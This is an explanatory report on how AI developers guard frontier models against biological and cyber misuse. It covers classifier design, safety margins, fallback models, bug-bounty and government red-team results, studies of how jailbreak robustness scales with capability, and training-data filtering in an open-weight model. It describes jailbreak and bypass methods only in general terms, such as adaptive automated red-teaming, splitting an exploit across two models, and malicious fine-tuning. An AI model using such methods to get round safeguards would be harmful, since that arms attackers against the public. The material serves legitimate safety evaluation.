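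Anthropic kept the same biology safeguards for Fable 5.1, which it released on 1 September. In the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but fell short of the next threshold, which concerns novel weapons. It held this judgment "with some uncertainty". If the judgment was right, keeping the safeguards was reasonable because they had to cover the same kind of danger as before.

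Fable 5.1 also shows why a separate classifier is useful, because it doesn't depend on whether the model itself refuses. Without the classifiers and the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, Fable 5.1 did worse than its predecessor in long test conversations about biological weapons. Refusal training had become less effective from one generation to the next, as it had in biology between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6.

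### The cybersecurity trial on Opus 4.7

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional ability to find and exploit software flaws, only to a limited group of defenders. Anthropic planned to test new cyber safeguards on less capable models before releasing a model with similar abilities to the public. Claude Opus 4.7, released that month, was the first model used for this testing. During its training, Anthropic experimented with ways to specifically reduce its cyber skills. Anthropic also added safeguards that detect and block prohibited or high-risk security requests.

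A trial like this is a good way to find false alarms. Programmers ask different models for much the same things, so a classifier that mistakes a routine repair for an attack on one model will probably do so on the next. To check the Fable classifiers for false alarms, Anthropic later sampled security conversations from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, picked out the purely defensive ones, and measured how many the classifiers would block. A public release also attracts common attacks, such as jailbreak prompts that people copy from one another.

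The trial could not show how hard attackers would work to get past the safeguards on a stronger model. In one Anthropic test, models try to build working exploits for flaws in an old version of Firefox with some of its defences removed. Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8% of attempts and Mythos 5 in 88.4%. An attacker who spends two weeks getting past the safeguards on Opus 4.8 gains a model that usually fails at this task, while the same effort on Fable 5 could yield one that usually succeeds. If few people seriously attack the weaker model, its safeguards will look better than they are. Anthropic may have made Opus 4.7 an even less attractive target by trying to reduce its cyber skills.

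A weaker model also produces fewer examples of advanced misuse because it rarely reaches the later stages of a complex attack, so Anthropic had to get such examples elsewhere. It trained the Fable classifiers on a collection of harmful exchanges, imitations of the jailbreaks that worried it most, and attacks generated by its automated red-teamers, with extra weight on long tasks.

The safeguards on Opus 4.7 were also much weaker than those Anthropic later put on Fable 5. Anthropic built an automated red-teamer that had up to 400 turns to get a model through a short offensive task, and could go back to an earlier point whenever the safeguards blocked it. It completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, but only 5% with Fable 5. Many of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic didn't consider the 5% a significant weakness. Still, because the red-teamer succeeded so often with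 Opus 4.7, the trial could not have shown that the model's safeguards were ready for a stronger one. Anthropic kept the design and what it had learned about ordinary traffic, then made the system much stricter.

### What Fable 5 blocks in cybersecurity

Fable 5's cyber safeguard uses the two-stage design of Constitutional Classifiers++. A probe screens all traffic, and a trained language model then checks whatever the probe flags. The final decision combines both results.

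Anthropic divides security requests into four categories:

| Category | Examples | Treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Authorised break-in tests, building exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models would miss | Block in the general release |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
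| Benign use | Writing secure code, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, with some false alarms |

The high-risk category includes a lot of normal professional work. Anthropic says it blocks these requests until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are legitimate.

Finding flaws appears in two categories because its risk depends on whether other available models can do the same. If many public models can find a flaw, blocking Fable 5 from finding it hampers defenders and barely slows attackers. The block is useful when only Fable 5 can find the flaw. The same request to the same model can therefore move from high risk to low risk as competitors' models improve. In biology, the old coverage became too narrow as models improved, but under this rule coverage in cybersecurity can also become too broad.

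### The safety margin and the fallback

The "safety margin" is the set of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless. A wide margin lets through only requests that look very clearly safe. Anthropic set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for earlier models to be more confident of catching harmful requests.

A simple calculation shows why a stronger model calls for a wider margin. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *f* the cost of blocking a harmless request and *m* the cost of allowing a harmful one. Blocking is worthwhile when the expected cost of allowing the request, *p* × *m*, exceeds the expected cost of blocking it, (1 − *p*) × *f*. This is the same as

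*p* > *f* / (*f* + *m*)

Suppose that allowing a harmful request is 99 times as costly as blocking a harmless one. The developer should then block anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If a successor makes each harmful answer ten times as costly, the cutoff falls to about 0.1%. All the requests between 0.1% and 1% now belong in the safety margin, although the classifier is no better or worse than before. (The numbers are invented, and Anthropic doesn't publish a cutoff of this kind.)

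A wide margin also makes the classifier more robust. Attackers disguise harmful requests to make them look less suspicious, and a wide margin lets the classifier catch requests whose disguise only partly works.

The fallback makes false alarms less disruptive. When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, most products pass it to Opus 4.8 and tell the user, so a programmer who was wrongly flagged still gets a competent answer. In the formula, this lowers *f* and justifies an even wider margin. OpenAI had used a similar switch to a weaker model with GPT-5.3-Codex, then dropped it for GPT-5.4.

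Early data from Anthropic showed a fallback in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions. This average is a poor guide to the rate for security professionals and biologists, who would have triggered the classifiers far more often than other users. The safeguards can also reduce performance outside the blocked subjects. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below the otherwise identical Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because the cyber safeguards interrupted tasks unrelated to attacks.

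For an attacker who can't get past the classifiers, Fable 5 is only as useful as the model behind it. The classifiers fired consistently on Anthropic's cyber tests, and the company concluded that Fable 5 offered no cyber uplift over Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, a test of exploit-building, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns. Nobody tried to evade the classifiers in these runs, so the result demonstrates their coverage but doesn't show how well they withstand evasion.

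The choice of fallback model is therefore also a safeguard. Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 as the cyber fallback for Fable 5.1, although the newer Opus 5 was available. A likely reason is that Opus 5 built working Firefox exploits in 52.4% of attempts, about six times the rate of Opus 4.8.

### How well the Fable 5 safeguards withstood attack at launch

Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". It also expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, and planned to make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale. To help with detection, it began keeping all traffic on Fable 5 and similar models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic.

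The launch announcement mentioned more than 1,000 hours of bug-bounty testing without a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's fuller account shows that these hours went into attacks on Opus 4.8, protected by the same classifier as Fable 5 and by a probe trained on the same data:

| Test | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two jailbreaks for single tasks |
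| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No successful jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one attack, about five more looking for a universal one | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single questions, then some multi-step tasks; no reliable completion of long ones |

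The bounty also tested safeguards on a weaker model, but it was a better test than the release of Opus 4.7. Anthropic paid people to attack, which partly made up for the weaker model being less rewarding to break, and the safeguards were close to the final version. Opus 4.8 could usually complete the test tasks, so when an attack failed, the safeguards were probably the reason. However, participants could not automate attacks, because they had no programmatic access, or rewind a conversation after a block. Anthropic's own automated red-teamer could do both.

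The UK AI Security Institute tested the launch version and got the model to answer single questions about offensive security within hours. After about two more days, its jailbreaks sometimes got the model through several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it through a long one. The Institute was still working on the attack when Fable 5 went on sale.

This result may not be comparable with the one for GPT-5.5, where six hours of expert work produced a universal jailbreak that also worked on longer tasks. The Institute warned against such comparisons because it had little time and had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. Its result does suggest that long attacks were harder than single questions, which OpenAI's argument about chains of steps depends on. But the testers had made considerable progress in less time than Anthropic expected its classifiers to withstand.

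After a bypass that month led the United States government to restrict the model, Anthropic deployed a new classifier that blocks the bypass technique in over 99% of cases, Poireault reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026).

### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating how serious a jailbreak is. It runs from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. The score depends on how much more an attacker can do with the jailbreak than with existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily an attacker could discover it.

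The first of these factors changes over time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. The jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, before anyone knew of the flaw. Today it scores zero because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

The scale makes it easier to separate trivial bypasses from dangerous ones, but it also changes what Anthropic's assurances cover. For Fable 5, Anthropic emphasised that bounty hunters had found no universal jailbreak. For Fable 5.1, it said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. To be critical, a jailbreak must be universal, easy to discover and easy to use, and the model must give attackers a lot of help. A universal jailbreak that took specialists months to find, or that a trusted tester kept confidential, would score zero for discoverability and so might not count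 as critical, even though a foreign intelligence service that found the same jailbreak could use it. Anthropic can correct for this by raising a score above the calculated level.

### Fable 5.1 allows more bug-finding

The model behind Fable 5.1 was better at attacking software than its predecessor. On the Firefox test, it built working exploits in 98% of attempts, up from 88.4%. Anthropic cited this greater ability as its reason for again choosing a wide safety margin. Yet it allowed Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws, an important activity it had restricted on Fable 5.

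Anthropic continued to block searches for flaws in compiled programs, the form that computers run. Attackers often have only the compiled program, while defenders usually have their own source code. Allowing source-code searches also carried less risk, because Anthropic already allowed them for everyone on Opus 5, and the new model had a similar success rate in tests of finding flaws in open-source software. It produced at least a crash in 78.7% of trials, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5. The new model's advantage was in turning flaws into exploits, which Anthropic continued to block.

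The retrained system also blocked fewer defensive programming tasks than Fable 5 had at launch, though still more than Opus 5. It caught essentially all of Anthropic's set of harmful examples, and was about as robust as Fable 5 against an updated version of the automated red-teamer. Anthropic had changed what the system blocked, apparently without making it less robust, on a model with more dangerous abilities.

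Outside tests had similar results. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for known flaws. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, however, the testers obtained an exploit by combining permitted material from Fable 5.1 with the work of a second, less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could produce comparable results by themselves, in which case Fable 5.1 added little. The same approach could matter more if a future model's permitted answers are much more useful, and a classifier that covers only one developer's model can screen only the part of the work done with that model.

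### What changed for Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards allow the company to offer the model to all users, while approved organisations can apply for the less restricted Mythos 5.2.

The main change for ordinary users is fewer interruptions from the safeguards. In early testing on Anthropic's products, Fable 5.2 produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology (Pogorelec, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). The classifiers still block exploit development, authorised penetration testing and most biology research. Blocked cyber requests go to Opus 4.8, as they have since June, and blocked biology requests go to Opus 5.

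Biology fallbacks appear to have fallen by more than 90% since June. The August update left about 15% of the original fallbacks, and a further cut of 40% would leave 9% (0.15 × 0.6). This is only a rough estimate because the two figures come from different models and different traffic.

Meanwhile, the underlying model has become more capable. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the flaw-finding results of Mythos 5.1 in its scans. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a biology test from the new system card in which teams of experts worked on difficult problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. But no team scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was poor at judging which ideas were new.

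By the earlier calculation, a more dangerous model should have a wider safety margin unless its classifier has improved. Anthropic says the Fable 5.2 safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. If so, the classifier must have become better at telling harmless requests from dangerous ones, which is plausible after months of real traffic and repeated retraining. The fall in blocks can't confirm this improvement, because a laxer classifier would also block less. Giving the same skilled testers equal time against both versions would provide stronger evidence.

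Anthropic also decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the threshold for help with novel biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts that this kind of test would reveal a sudden jump in ability in advance. If the test missed such a jump, Anthropic could be relying on a classifier that was still hard to bypass but had the wrong list of things to block.

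## Experiments on how hard models are to jailbreak as abilities grow

Several research groups have run the same attacks against many models to test whether more capable models are generally harder to jailbreak. Test results from OpenAI's and Anthropic's releases can't show this, because testers had different access and different amounts of time for each release. If robustness increases with ability, a successor gets some protection without extra work; otherwise, the developer has to build that protection again for each model.

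### Model size and robustness

In July 2024, FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, posted early results on whether larger models are more robust. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* tested Pythia, a family of language models that differ in size but share the same training data. Larger models tended to be more robust, but the effect was weak. Chance differences in training could outweigh a doubling in size, and sometimes a tenfold increase.

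The full study, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), covered models from about 8 million to 14 billion parameters. Most of the tasks were simple classifications, such as deciding whether an email is spam, and an attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one. On film reviews, attacks worked nearly always against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against a model with 12 billion parameters. On spam, however, one model was easier to fool than another that was more than 50 times smaller. On a third task, comparing the lengths of words, size made no apparent difference.

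Adversarial training, in which developers attack a model and then train it on the attacked examples, helped much more reliably. On several tasks, it reduced the attacks' success rate from above 90% to below 20% in five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computing power to become equally robust.

Howe and colleagues also compared the computing power needed for attack and defence. For every model size, when the defender doubled the computing power used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by less than doubling their own. Larger models shifted this balance towards the defender. If the trend continued, attacking a large enough model would take more computing power than defending it, but this is a long extrapolation from small models doing simple tasks.

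In the published study, small models benefited more than large ones from training against a weak attack. This contradicts FAR.AI's 2024 post, which reported that such training helped against a stronger attack only if the model was large enough. Large models were better at resisting the attack when the researchers changed it slightly, but no model reliably resisted it after a bigger change.

Since most of the models in this study were classifiers, the results are also relevant to the filters around a chatbot. A developer who replaces a filter with a bigger one can't assume the new one will be harder to fool.

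A later study, *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026), measured how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on half of a set of harmful requests. From a model with 0.5 billion parameters to one with 7 billion, the computation needed rose 20-fold for one attack and 2.8-fold for a second, less computationally demanding attack. Much of the 20-fold increase probably comes from running a model 14 times larger, because the first attack runs the target model many times at each step. Within ten attempts, the second attack still succeeded on 94% of requests against the larger model, compared with 99% against the smaller.

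Ehghaghi and colleagues also attacked one 8-billion-parameter model after each stage of the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The cheap attack succeeded on 50% of requests after the first stage, 67% after the second and 90% after the third. A developer can therefore weaken a model's refusals while improving it in other ways. This seems to have happened in biology with GPT-5.6 and Fable 5.1.

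### The gap between attacker and target

A model's size is only a rough guide to its ability, and attackers differ in ability too. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) accounted for both in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* by having language models attack other language models.

The attackers were 22 open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The researchers first removed the attackers' refusal training so that they would take part. The 29 targets included the original versions of these models as well as closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The study tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target.

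Panfilov and colleagues measured a model's ability by its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics. They gave each attacker 50 harmful requests from the standard HarmBench collection and up to about 25 attempts at each. A request counted as a success if an AI judge that took no part in the attack rated any of the answers harmful. If the researchers had tried several attack methods with the same attacker and target, they kept the best result. The success rate therefore measures how often a persistent attacker succeeds, which is much higher than the chance that a single attempt works.

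Attackers' average success rose almost linearly with their MMLU-Pro scores. Targets became harder to jailbreak as their scores rose, slowly at first and then quickly once they were more capable than the strongest attacker.

To describe this, the researchers used the logit, a function that stretches out differences near 0 and 1:

logit(*x*) = ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

They then fitted this relation separately for each target:

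δ = logit(*a*) − logit(*t*)

logit(*p*) = *k* × δ + *b*

The symbols mean:

- *a* is the attacker's MMLU-Pro score, as a fraction between 0 and 1.
- *t* is the target's score.
- δ is the capability gap, which is negative if the target is more capable.
- *p* is the predicted share of harmful requests for which the attack succeeds.
- *k* is how strongly success depends on the gap.
- *b* sets the success rate of an attacker exactly as capable as the target. It is lower for targets with stronger safety training.

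The logit is useful because the same difference in score can mean different things. A model that improves from 0.20 to 0.30 still gets most questions wrong, while one that improves from 0.89 to 0.99 eliminates ten of every eleven errors.

Take Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta that scored 0.59. Its fitted values are *k* = 1.65 and *b* = 1.52. If the attacker is Qwen-2.5-7B, which scored 0.46, the gap is

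δ = logit(0.46) − logit(0.59) = −0.16 − 0.36 = −0.52

and the prediction is

logit(*p*) = 1.65 × (−0.52) + 1.52 = 0.66

Converting back from the logit gives *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.66)), or about 66%. The same calculation for other attackers gives:

| Attacker | Score | Gap | Predicted success against Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.21 | −1.69 | 22% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.46 | −0.52 | 66% |
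| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.59 | 0 | 82% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 0.62 | 0.13 | 85% |

For this target, the formula accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in success between attackers. For the most capable targets, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it accounts for only about 30%. Every attacker in the study was weaker than these two models, so there was little data on how well an equal or stronger attacker would do against them. This seriously limits predictions of how robust their successors will be, since o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are the targets most like those successors.

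### When attackers get stronger models too

If Meta replaced Llama-3.1-70B with a successor that scored 0.80 and had the same *k* and *b*, the success rate of Qwen-2.5-7B as an attacker would fall from 66% to 26%. But if the attacker switched to a model that scored 0.70, the rate would go back up to 65%. A more capable successor is therefore safer against the same attacker, but may be no safer once attackers also use more capable models.

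The same formula applies to a model already on the market. Its ability stays the same while attackers get better models, so its robustness declines. Panfilov and colleagues recommend testing deployed systems again whenever someone releases a substantially stronger open-weight model. Another company's release can make a developer's old test results obsolete, which limits how long the developer can rely on them.

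The study didn't test separate classifiers, but its results suggest a risk in reusing a text classifier from the previous generation of models. A model's own refusals may improve as it becomes more capable, but an unchanged classifier won't. If classifiers follow the same pattern as the targets in this study, attackers will get past an unchanged one more often as they grow stronger. Retraining the classifier on new attacks, or building it from a stronger model, could offset this.

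The most effective of the four attack methods in the study also let attackers succeed against targets further above their own capability level. Attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores in social-science subjects such as psychology, perhaps because jailbreaking draws on some of the same skills as persuading a person. Panfilov and colleagues therefore want developers to test how well a new model can attack others before releasing it.

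Safety training can matter more than the capability gap. According to the fitted values, an equally capable attacker would succeed on about 95% of requests against Qwen-2.5-32B but only about 2% against Llama-2-7B, though the second figure is rough because the formula fits that model poorly. Three Llama 2 models and the smaller of two early Llama 3 models were much harder to jailbreak than expected from their abilities. The Llama 2 models were known for refusing some harmless requests too, and the Llama 3 model had apparently received adversarial training. This extra robustness did not carry over to later, more capable Llama models.

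### The forecast for human attackers

Panfilov and colleagues used their results to forecast how well human red-teamers will do against future models. They assumed that a human would score 0.898 on MMLU-Pro and used typical values from their fits, *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79.

This *b* seems to have a different meaning from the one in the formula. If it had the same meaning, a human would succeed on only 31% of requests against an equally capable model, which is lower than most of the individual fits imply. The number makes more sense as the gap at which the success rate is 50%:

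logit(*p*) = 1.73 × (δ + 0.79)

On this reading, a human would succeed on about 80% of requests against an equally capable model, 51% against one that scored 0.95, and 6% against one that scored 0.99.

The direction of this forecast is plausible for a person whose skills and methods never change, but the numbers deserve little confidence. A rise from 0.95 to 0.99 means four more correct answers per hundred questions, and in the forecast those four answers correspond to a huge increase in robustness. The researchers also point out that people learn from one attack to the next and use tactics that the study didn't cover. Human red-teamers can use AI models too, in which case their ability isn't fixed.

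### The UK AI Security Institute's comparison of deployed systems

The UK AI Security Institute has tested safeguards from most of the leading developers. It measures how long its own experts take to find a universal jailbreak, including the time spent getting past both classifiers and the model's refusals. Xander Davies, who works on these tests, compared the results in a December 2025 talk (Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*).

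The talk's main example was a pair of models released six months apart. The experts jailbroke the first in about ten minutes, using an attack that was already public. The second took them more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long. They still succeeded, as they had with every model they had tried. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the same month, also notes that jailbreaks were taking more expert time only for certain models and categories of request.

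Davies attributed the improvement mainly to companies' investment in safeguards, such as separate classifiers and extra training, rather than to smarter models. The best evidence for this comes from tests on a single model, whose developers had worked hardest to prevent biological misuse. The experts needed about five hours to get it to help with a narrow set of biological misuse requests, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The model's general ability was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the 30-fold difference.

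Time is a rough measure, as Davies acknowledged. The testers keep improving, so seven hours of their work at the end of the six months may reflect more skill than seven hours at the start. If so, the safeguards improved by more than the times suggest. Davies still thought developers were "a long way from cracking it" against determined attackers.

### Why ability predicted so little

Davies also used scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, as a measure of models' general ability and compared them with the models' robustness in a red-teaming contest that the Institute ran with Gray Swan, a security company. Models with higher scores were slightly more robust, but the relationship was weak (R² = 0.097).

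R² measures how well a straight line through the data predicts one quantity from another, on a scale from 0 (the line has no predictive value) to 1 (every model lies exactly on the line). An R² of 0.097 means that differences in ability account for about 10% of the variation in robustness between models. The other 90% comes from everything else, including safety training and chance. The corresponding correlation is the square root of R², about 0.31.

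*Current State of AI Agent Security*, another FAR.AI talk, describes what was probably the same contest. Participants made more than 2 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and succeeded with every agent. An attack that worked on one model worked on another 15% to 50% of the time, depending on the model. This overlap matters for a successor because it may share weaknesses with earlier models.

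The contest's R² of 0.097 looks hard to reconcile with the results of Panfilov and colleagues, who found an R² of 0.83 between targets' scores and the best success rate that any attacker achieved. Both involved attacks on models, so the difference between testing models and testing whole systems doesn't explain the gap, though it matters for the rise from ten minutes to seven hours.

Part of the explanation is that the figure of 0.83 leaves out the four unusually robust Llama models. The study also included some very weak models, and a wide range of abilities makes a trend easier to see. If a contest compares only fairly capable models, differences in their safety training can hide the effect of ability.

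The attackers were also different. Skilled people may still be more capable than the models at this kind of task, in which case the formula predicts that improvements in the target make little difference. With the values for Llama-3.1-70B, it gives a success rate of 99% for an attacker with a lead of 2 on the logit scale, and 96% if the target improves enough to halve that lead. The same improvement would make a much larger difference against an attacker slightly weaker than the target.

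The two results are therefore compatible. Greater ability can make a model harder for a given attacker to jailbreak, but it is a poor predictor of which of several commercial models will be the most robust. The second point matters more to a developer planning a successor, because the expected increase in ability is no substitute for work on the safeguards.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI published a comparison of four developers' strongest available models, tested through their APIs, as customers would use them. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), describes how the researchers assembled 1,500 attacks from a catalogue of common jailbreak techniques. They combined techniques at random for 1,000 of the attacks, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500.

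The researchers tested the attacks on requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, they first tried each attack on a few requests and dropped it if it did badly. A remaining attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one field. This definition is looser than one that requires a jailbreak to work in every field.

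| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-chosen attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It is a statistical lower bound, because the researchers found no jailbreak they could use to calculate an actual cost. All the costs assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for estimating what a criminal would pay.

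Timm and colleagues link the strong results of Fable 5 and Sol to more than a year of work on layered defences, and note that other developers could adopt methods that are already public. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI and contributed to both this report and the 2024 study, was until recently fairly pessimistic about defences against people who want to use AI for mass harm, according to the podcast The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

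The zeros don't rule out a large number of universal jailbreaks. The catalogue allows more than 100 million combinations. If one in a thousand worked, there would be over 100,000 universal jailbreaks, but a random sample of 1,000 combinations would still miss all of them about 37% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The expert-chosen attacks make it less likely that many easy jailbreaks remain, but they also came from the catalogue.

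More importantly, the researchers excluded attacks that adapt to the target's responses, because these would have cost too much at this scale. NIST, the United States standards agency, argues that security tests need to keep changing because real attackers tailor their methods to particular defences. The UK institute's experts did adapt their attacks when they tested Sol, which is why they could still jailbreak a model in a few hours even if it had no failures in this experiment.

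The leaderboard also can't show whether safeguards improved between generations when both models score zero. Its fixed attacks found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 either. But Anthropic's automated red-teamer, which adapted its attacks, was far less successful against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8, a difference the fixed attacks were too weak to reveal.

Two versions of Grok offer a more informative comparison. The expert-chosen attacks included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 and none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more for Grok 4.5 overall. This pattern looks more like the result of targeted work on biology than of greater ability, which should have improved robustness in all five fields if it were the main source of protection. F5 Labs' later *CASI and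 ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.7 third, but this doesn't show that Grok's safeguards have since improved, because the ranking comes from a security vendor that uses a different method.

These differences between developers matter because an attacker can choose which model to use. If Fable 5 refuses a request, the attacker can try Grok instead, and is worse off only to the extent that Grok is less capable. FAR.AI didn't measure that difference in capability, since its tests checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were accurate.

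Older research suggested that jailbreaking makes a model less useful, which would limit the damage. Timm and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that this loss disappears as models become more capable, and OpenAI's test of Sol under a jailbreak fits that finding. An attacker who jailbreaks a successor model is therefore likely to get nearly all of its abilities, including those its predecessor lacked.

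## Open-weight models, whose safeguards cannot be updated after release

Anthropic could change the biology block on Fable 5 two months after launch because people used the model through servers that Anthropic controlled. A developer that releases an open-weight model can still screen requests on its own service, but it cannot add a classifier to the copies on other people's computers, monitor how people use them, or take them back. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes the UK AI Security Institute's warning that the growing cyber abilities of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse."

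Any protection that remains must be in the model's parameters, or weights, and users can change those too. They usually do so by fine-tuning, which is training a finished model further on a fairly small set of new examples. Refusal training gives little protection against this because it leaves the underlying ability in place. Unlearning, which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, has also been fragile. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), researchers broke leading unlearning methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

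*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for worst-case assessments of open-weight models to include malicious fine-tuning. This makes the release decision much harder, because the developer has to estimate what other people could modify the model to do, including with methods not yet invented.

A more promising approach is to keep the model from acquiring the ability by filtering dangerous material out of its training data. The developer must also filter the data for any newly trained successor, so only the design of this safeguard can carry over.

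### How much Moonshot's filtering achieved

The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of the earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the late stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

As this post-training grew, the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that Moonshot attributed some of the skill to security material mixed into general training data, and some to security exercises among the practice tasks. Moonshot removed both and kept the general programming tasks. It said it wanted to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). Anthropic had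 also tried to reduce the cyber skills of Opus 4.7, but it had classifiers as a backup.

Moonshot then measured the effect on an internal test, in which the model had three attempts to build a working exploit for each of a set of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

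| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the extra training would have added 90.5 − 33.3 = 57.2 points. The removal took away 90.5 − 81.0 = 9.5 points, and

9.5 / 57.2 ≈ 0.17

so it cancelled about a sixth of the gain. The released model still solves more than twice as many tasks as its predecessor.

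This calculation may understate the effect because the unfiltered version scored close to the maximum. The removal doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. Calculated on the logit scale, the removal cancelled about 27% of the gain. Most of the gain remained in both calculations.

If Moonshot repeats the removal on the next model and it again cancels a sixth of the improvement, that model will be considerably more dangerous than K3.1 Pro. To keep cyber ability from rising, the removal would have to cancel the whole gain each time. That is difficult when the developer is trying to improve general programming, because building an exploit is largely a programming task. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities so closely tied to useful ones, and gives offensive and defensive security as the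 example.

Moonshot's comparison is unusually informative because few developers publish scores with and without a safeguard. But it is only one test of one skill. Moonshot gave the model the source code and a hint, so the score is little evidence of whether it can find flaws in unfamiliar software or carry an attack through a whole network. Moonshot also tested the model only as released, and an attacker who fine-tuned K3.1 Pro on security tasks might recover the missing 9.5 points or gain even more.

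### Behind the frontier, but available to everyone

Moonshot justifies releasing K3.1 Pro partly on the grounds that closed models released three or more months earlier are still ahead of it. It also expects open weights to help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review, and thinks capabilities should spread gradually.

DeepSeek's score supports part of this. An attacker who can already download a model that solves 85.7% of the tasks gains little on this test from one that solves 81%. The unfiltered version would have scored highest of the open models in the table. The removal may therefore have made more difference to the additional risk than the one-sixth figure suggests.

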